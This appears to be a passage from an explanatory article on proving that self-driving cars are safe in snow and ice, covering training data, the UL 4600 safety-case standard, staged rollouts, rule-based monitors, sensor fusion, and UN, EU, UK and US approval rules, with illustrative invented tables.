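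A network could meet that figure by missing one frame in twenty for every sign, which would hardly matter, or by missing one sign in twenty completely. The distance of 80 m also depends on assumptions about speed and braking. With a reaction time of one second, a car can stop within 80 m from 97 km/h on dry asphalt, but only from 68 km/h on packed snow and 42 km/h on ice.

Hawkins then turns the safety requirements into a score that the network must reach over a range of conditions. The simplified list has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. Even without snow, which is not on the list, these levels make 1,728 combinations (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3), and the data are supposed to include every combination that can occur. The example has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, or roughly 1,200 per class, so many classes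 cannot have even one image of each combination.

The images come from Germany. Hawkins justifies using them on the grounds that the camera that took them performs comparably to the one on the car, and has the developer remove signs that do not exist in Britain. There are too few images of heavy rain, so the developer uses generative AI to create more. In the final tests, the chosen network meets the required score until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the software's scale. Like Pettersen and Zhu's percentages, that scale does not translate directly into metres of visibility.

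The specification allows all of this. The developer chooses the thresholds and conditions, and decides whether German roads are similar enough to British ones, but has to justify these choices. The specification also requires the developer to report known weaknesses, and the conditions in which they occur, to the people responsible for the rest of the vehicle. In the example, a separate team that did not develop the network compiles the final test data. This helps against wishful thinking, but the team can still overlook snow if it works from the same list as the developers.

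### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 is an American standard for judging the safety case of a whole vehicle that drives without human supervision. It first appeared in 2020, and the third edition (2023) added autonomous lorries. Koopman, who contributed much of the standard's content, told Mobility Engineering Tech, "We're not standardizing the product" (*Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*).

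The standard has long lists of topics for a safety case to consider. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and calls for developers to add items for their own ODD. A team preparing for Finland would therefore have to identify frozen slush on its own if the lists left it out.

An independent assessor has to review the safety case, but Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) explains that the assessor can work for the developer. The assessor mainly checks that the argument is complete and that each claim can be traced to its evidence. Experts on the development team judge the technical substance. They probably know the winter data best, but they work for the company that wants to launch. The developer does not have to show the safety case to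 the public or to any outside body.

Koopman defends this approach by saying that it leaves engineers free to choose their technology. A fixed driving test would also be flawed because developers could train their cars to pass it. The standard is less useful for a system like Tesla's in Finland, since it does not cover whether a human driver is alert and able to take over.

### Opening new conditions in stages

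A developer can limit the harm from an unknown weakness by starting with few cars, low speeds and trained drivers at the wheel. If a fault causes one injury crash per 100,000 km on snow and each car drives 1,000 km on snow in a month, a fleet of 5,000 cars will have about 50 such crashes that month, while a fleet of 50 will have an average of 0.5.

The small fleet also has a 61% chance of getting through the month without a crash, so a crash-free month doesn't show that the fault is absent. Developers can also count more frequent events, such as skids and sudden interventions by the driver. If there are 20 of these for every injury crash, the 50 cars should record about ten. But developers need to know that such events precede crashes on snow, and a driver who intervenes early may hide how serious the mistake would have been.

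Stages also have to include the conditions that matter, because a trial in dry December cold will not reveal a problem with wet slush in March. A company that has already announced a launch date may be tempted to treat an uneventful trial as a success, so it should write down beforehand what would make it stop.

### Checking the planner with simple rules

A rule-based monitor checks each plan from the learned planner and replaces an unsafe one, for example with a command to brake. One possible rule concerns the gap to the car in front. If both cars travel at speed v, and the car behind reacts after time t, then

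required gap = vt + v²/(2μ₁g) − v²/(2μ₂g)

where μ₁ is the grip of the car behind and μ₂ that of the car in front. As with the speed cap described earlier, engineers can verify the code, but the rule is only as good as the estimates it uses.

At 80 km/h, with a reaction time of half a second and equal grip, the rule requires a gap of 11 m. In the earlier example, where both cars brake on ice and only the front car has studded tyres, the correct gap is 137 m. A monitor that misclassifies the ice as wet asphalt and calculates the gap for equal grip will approve 11 m, even though its code runs correctly.

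A monitor may also rely on the planner's own list of objects, in which case it can't catch plans that are dangerous because perception missed an object. If missed objects cause half of the dangerous plans and poor planning causes the other half, a monitor that catches 99% of the poor planning will still approve just over half of all the dangerous plans.

The monitor therefore needs its own source of information. It might use lidar to check for anything solid in the car's path without identifying it, although heavy snowfall could then make the car brake unnecessarily. Software can also check images without recognizing what is in them. In Hawkins's example, it rejects images that are too dark, too noisy or affected by sensor damage before they reach the network, and a rejected image can trigger a safe response.

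Rules also cover only the hazards that somebody wrote down. A monitor that checks gaps and speed would not stop a car from entering a flooded road unless its rules treated deep water as an obstacle.

### Combining different kinds of sensors

Radar, lidar and cameras fail in different conditions, but the benefit of having several depends on what the car does when they disagree. The table shows an invented example with two sensors whose errors are independent. Each sensor misses 1% of pedestrians on clear roads and 20% in snow, and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of empty roads.

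| The car brakes when | Pedestrians missed, clear | Pedestrians missed, snow | False alarms, clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| its only sensor reports a pedestrian | 1% | 20% | 0.1% |
| either of two sensors does | 0.01% | 4% | 0.2% |
| both sensors do | 2% | 36% | 0.0001% |

If either sensor can trigger the brakes, the car misses far fewer pedestrians but brakes needlessly twice as often. Requiring both sensors to agree nearly eliminates false alarms, but the car then misses more pedestrians than it would with one sensor. Developers usually combine the raw data with more sophisticated methods, often another trained network. That network may learn from recordings made in good weather how much weight to give each sensor.

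Different sensors also don't guarantee different training data. If one fleet recorded all the camera and lidar data on summer roads, the camera and lidar networks may both fail to recognise a person half hidden behind a snowbank, because neither has had an example to learn from.

### How authorities decide

Authorities differ in how much evidence they require before launch, and few of their rules call for a new test when an approved car moves to another climate.

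| Rules | Who decides before launch | New test in a new climate? |
|---|---|---|
| UN regulation on automated driving | An approval authority in one participating country | Not automatically |
| EU rules for driverless vehicles | An approval authority in one member state | Not automatically |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The Transport Secretary | If the authorisation does not already cover it |
| US federal and state rules | The manufacturer, plus some states | No federal test |

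The UN vehicle forum voted for two sets of rules in June 2026. One is a regulation for countries that recognise each other's approvals, including Japan and most of Europe. The other is a global technical regulation, which suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. The first is not yet in force. According to the notice from the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of 30 July 2026.

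Both texts rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring after release than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to minutes collected by GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers must combine simulation with tests on tracks and real roads. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules but warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

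Mutual recognition saves countries from repeating each other's work, and UN News reports that avoiding differing national rules was one of the aims. But it makes the quality of winter evidence depend on the authority that grants the approval. At a meeting in January, Switzerland asked whether authorities that receive an approval from elsewhere would also have to meet a competence requirement. The British representative answered that only the authority granting the approval would, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A northern country might therefore receive a car approved for snow without having the expertise to check the evidence itself.

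The European Union has had its own rules for driverless vehicles since 2022, when the European Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The manufacturer sets the ODD and the criteria for acceptable risk. The system must recognise conditions such as snow and fog, anticipate when it will leave its ODD, and bring the car to a safe stop if it reaches the ODD's boundary. The operating manual must list restrictions, and the regulation gives "no snow" as an example. A car can therefore be legal without being able to drive on snow, as long as it can detect snow.

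The system must also obey the traffic rules of the country where it operates. A draft by the European Commission (2021) would have required manufacturers to list the member states and areas where the car had been assessed against local traffic rules, but the adopted application form omits this list. Member states keep the right to regulate how driverless vehicles operate in traffic, so Finland could restrict them on winter roads even though it would not normally repeat the approval tests.

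The European Union also limits exposure by capping the exemptions that let driverless vehicles onto the market at 1,500 registrations of each type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) starts to lift this limit for automated parking at speeds of up to 30 km/h. For parking, the new rules set out specific tests, such as stopping for a small object behind a bend on a ramp, but such a list is much easier to write for a car park than for all the roads of Finland.

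Driver-assistance systems follow different rules because the human remains responsible. Tesla's system was approved in Finland under those rules and Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation (2018/858), which covers technology that existing rules do not fit. Under Article 39, the first country's approval is provisional and valid only in that country until the EU decides. Other countries may accept it, as Finland did with the Dutch approval, but they can also refuse or ask for more evidence first. This gives a cold country more control than ordinary mutual recognition of approvals, although Article 39 does not itself require winter tests.

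Britain's Automated Vehicles Act (2024) links approval more closely to place. The Transport Secretary may authorise a car only if it can drive itself safely and legally in its intended locations and circumstances, so an authorisation for London need not cover a Highland road in January. Ministers must write safety principles that aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent" human drivers, which is higher than the average. If a company applied to drive everywhere in all weather, the detailed rules and the officials applying them would determine how much evidence from snow was enough, because the Act itself does not specify this.

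In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment and crash protection. None of these standards tests whether the software can drive on snow. NHTSA can investigate and press for a recall once a defect appears. States control access to their roads. California's 2018 rules for driverless services required companies to identify conditions in which their cars could not operate reliably, including snow and black ice. California also used its permits to take Waymo off the state's freeways. Some other states require much less, so a company can bring a system from a warm state to a cold one without any authority retesting it. More federal guidance may follow. In October 2026, NHTSA sent the UN's working group a list of possible chapters, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), that includes safety cases, roadworks and differing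 local laws.

### Proof first, or deployment first?

*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared releasing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all the short-term scenarios and in every long-term one, and in many of those long-term scenarios it saved over half a million more. This is partly because the cars can start replacing human drivers years earlier, and partly because developers can use the experience from that driving to improve them.

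The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin made a similar case in the New York Times in December 2025, using Waymo's safety record. He compared the record to a medical trial in which the treatment works so well that doctors stop early and offer it to everyone. The comparison is a good one, but doctors who stop a trial early have learned only about patients like those in the trial. Waymo's record is similarly limited to the conditions its cars drove in, which included almost no snow.

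Koopman argues for stronger evidence before a company removes the human driver, and he rejects future lives saved as an excuse for unnecessary risk today. He also objects to judging safety only by the total number of crashes, because a lower total can hide greater danger to some groups, such as pedestrians or road workers. His best reply to Kalra and Groves is that their calculation assumes the car is already 10% safer, which the developer has yet to show in a new climate.

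Supporters of early release can answer that a demand for complete proof would amount to a ban, because nobody can collect millions of winter miles without driving in winter. Countries don't demand such proof from human drivers either. A visitor with a Californian licence may drive in Lapland in January without taking a test on ice. But a visitor who misjudges an icy bend is only one driver, whereas every car in a fleet is prone to the same mistake.

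Much of the disagreement comes from treating approval as a single decision for all conditions. The table gives invented rates of injury crashes per million kilometres for a car that drives very well on clear roads and badly on snow.

| Who drives | Clear roads | Snow | Overall, 10% snow | Overall, 30% snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human always | 2.0 | 6.0 | 2.40 | 3.20 |
| Car always | 0.5 | 12.0 | 1.65 | 3.95 |
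| Car on clear roads, human on snow | 0.5 | 6.0 | 1.05 | 2.15 |

Where snow makes up 10% of driving, the car has 31% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, even though it is twice as dangerous as they are on snow. Banning it there would lead to more deaths than approving it, as Kalra and Groves would predict, but approving it for all weather would lead to more deaths than approving it only for clear roads. The EU regulation defines unreasonable risk by comparing the overall risk with that of a human driver in comparable situations within the ODD. A developer might read this as an average over all weather, which would let good driving in summer offset bad driving in winter, so a regulator in a cold country has good reason to insist on a separate comparison for snow.

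Choosing the best arrangement in the table still requires knowing that the car's rate on snow is 12 and not 3. At a rate of 3, keeping the car off snowy roads would cause injuries. Trained drivers can collect some of the evidence, mainly at the company's expense, and a small driverless fleet at low speed can collect more. Delay also does less harm while the fleet is small. Finland has roughly 200 road deaths a year, and cars that can use Tesla's system make up about 0.3% of its vehicles. Even if the system halved the risk of death in those cars, and they accounted for 0.3% of the deaths, waiting through a four-month winter would lead to about 0.1 extra deaths on average. If half the country's cars had such a system, the same wait would lead to about 17 extra deaths.
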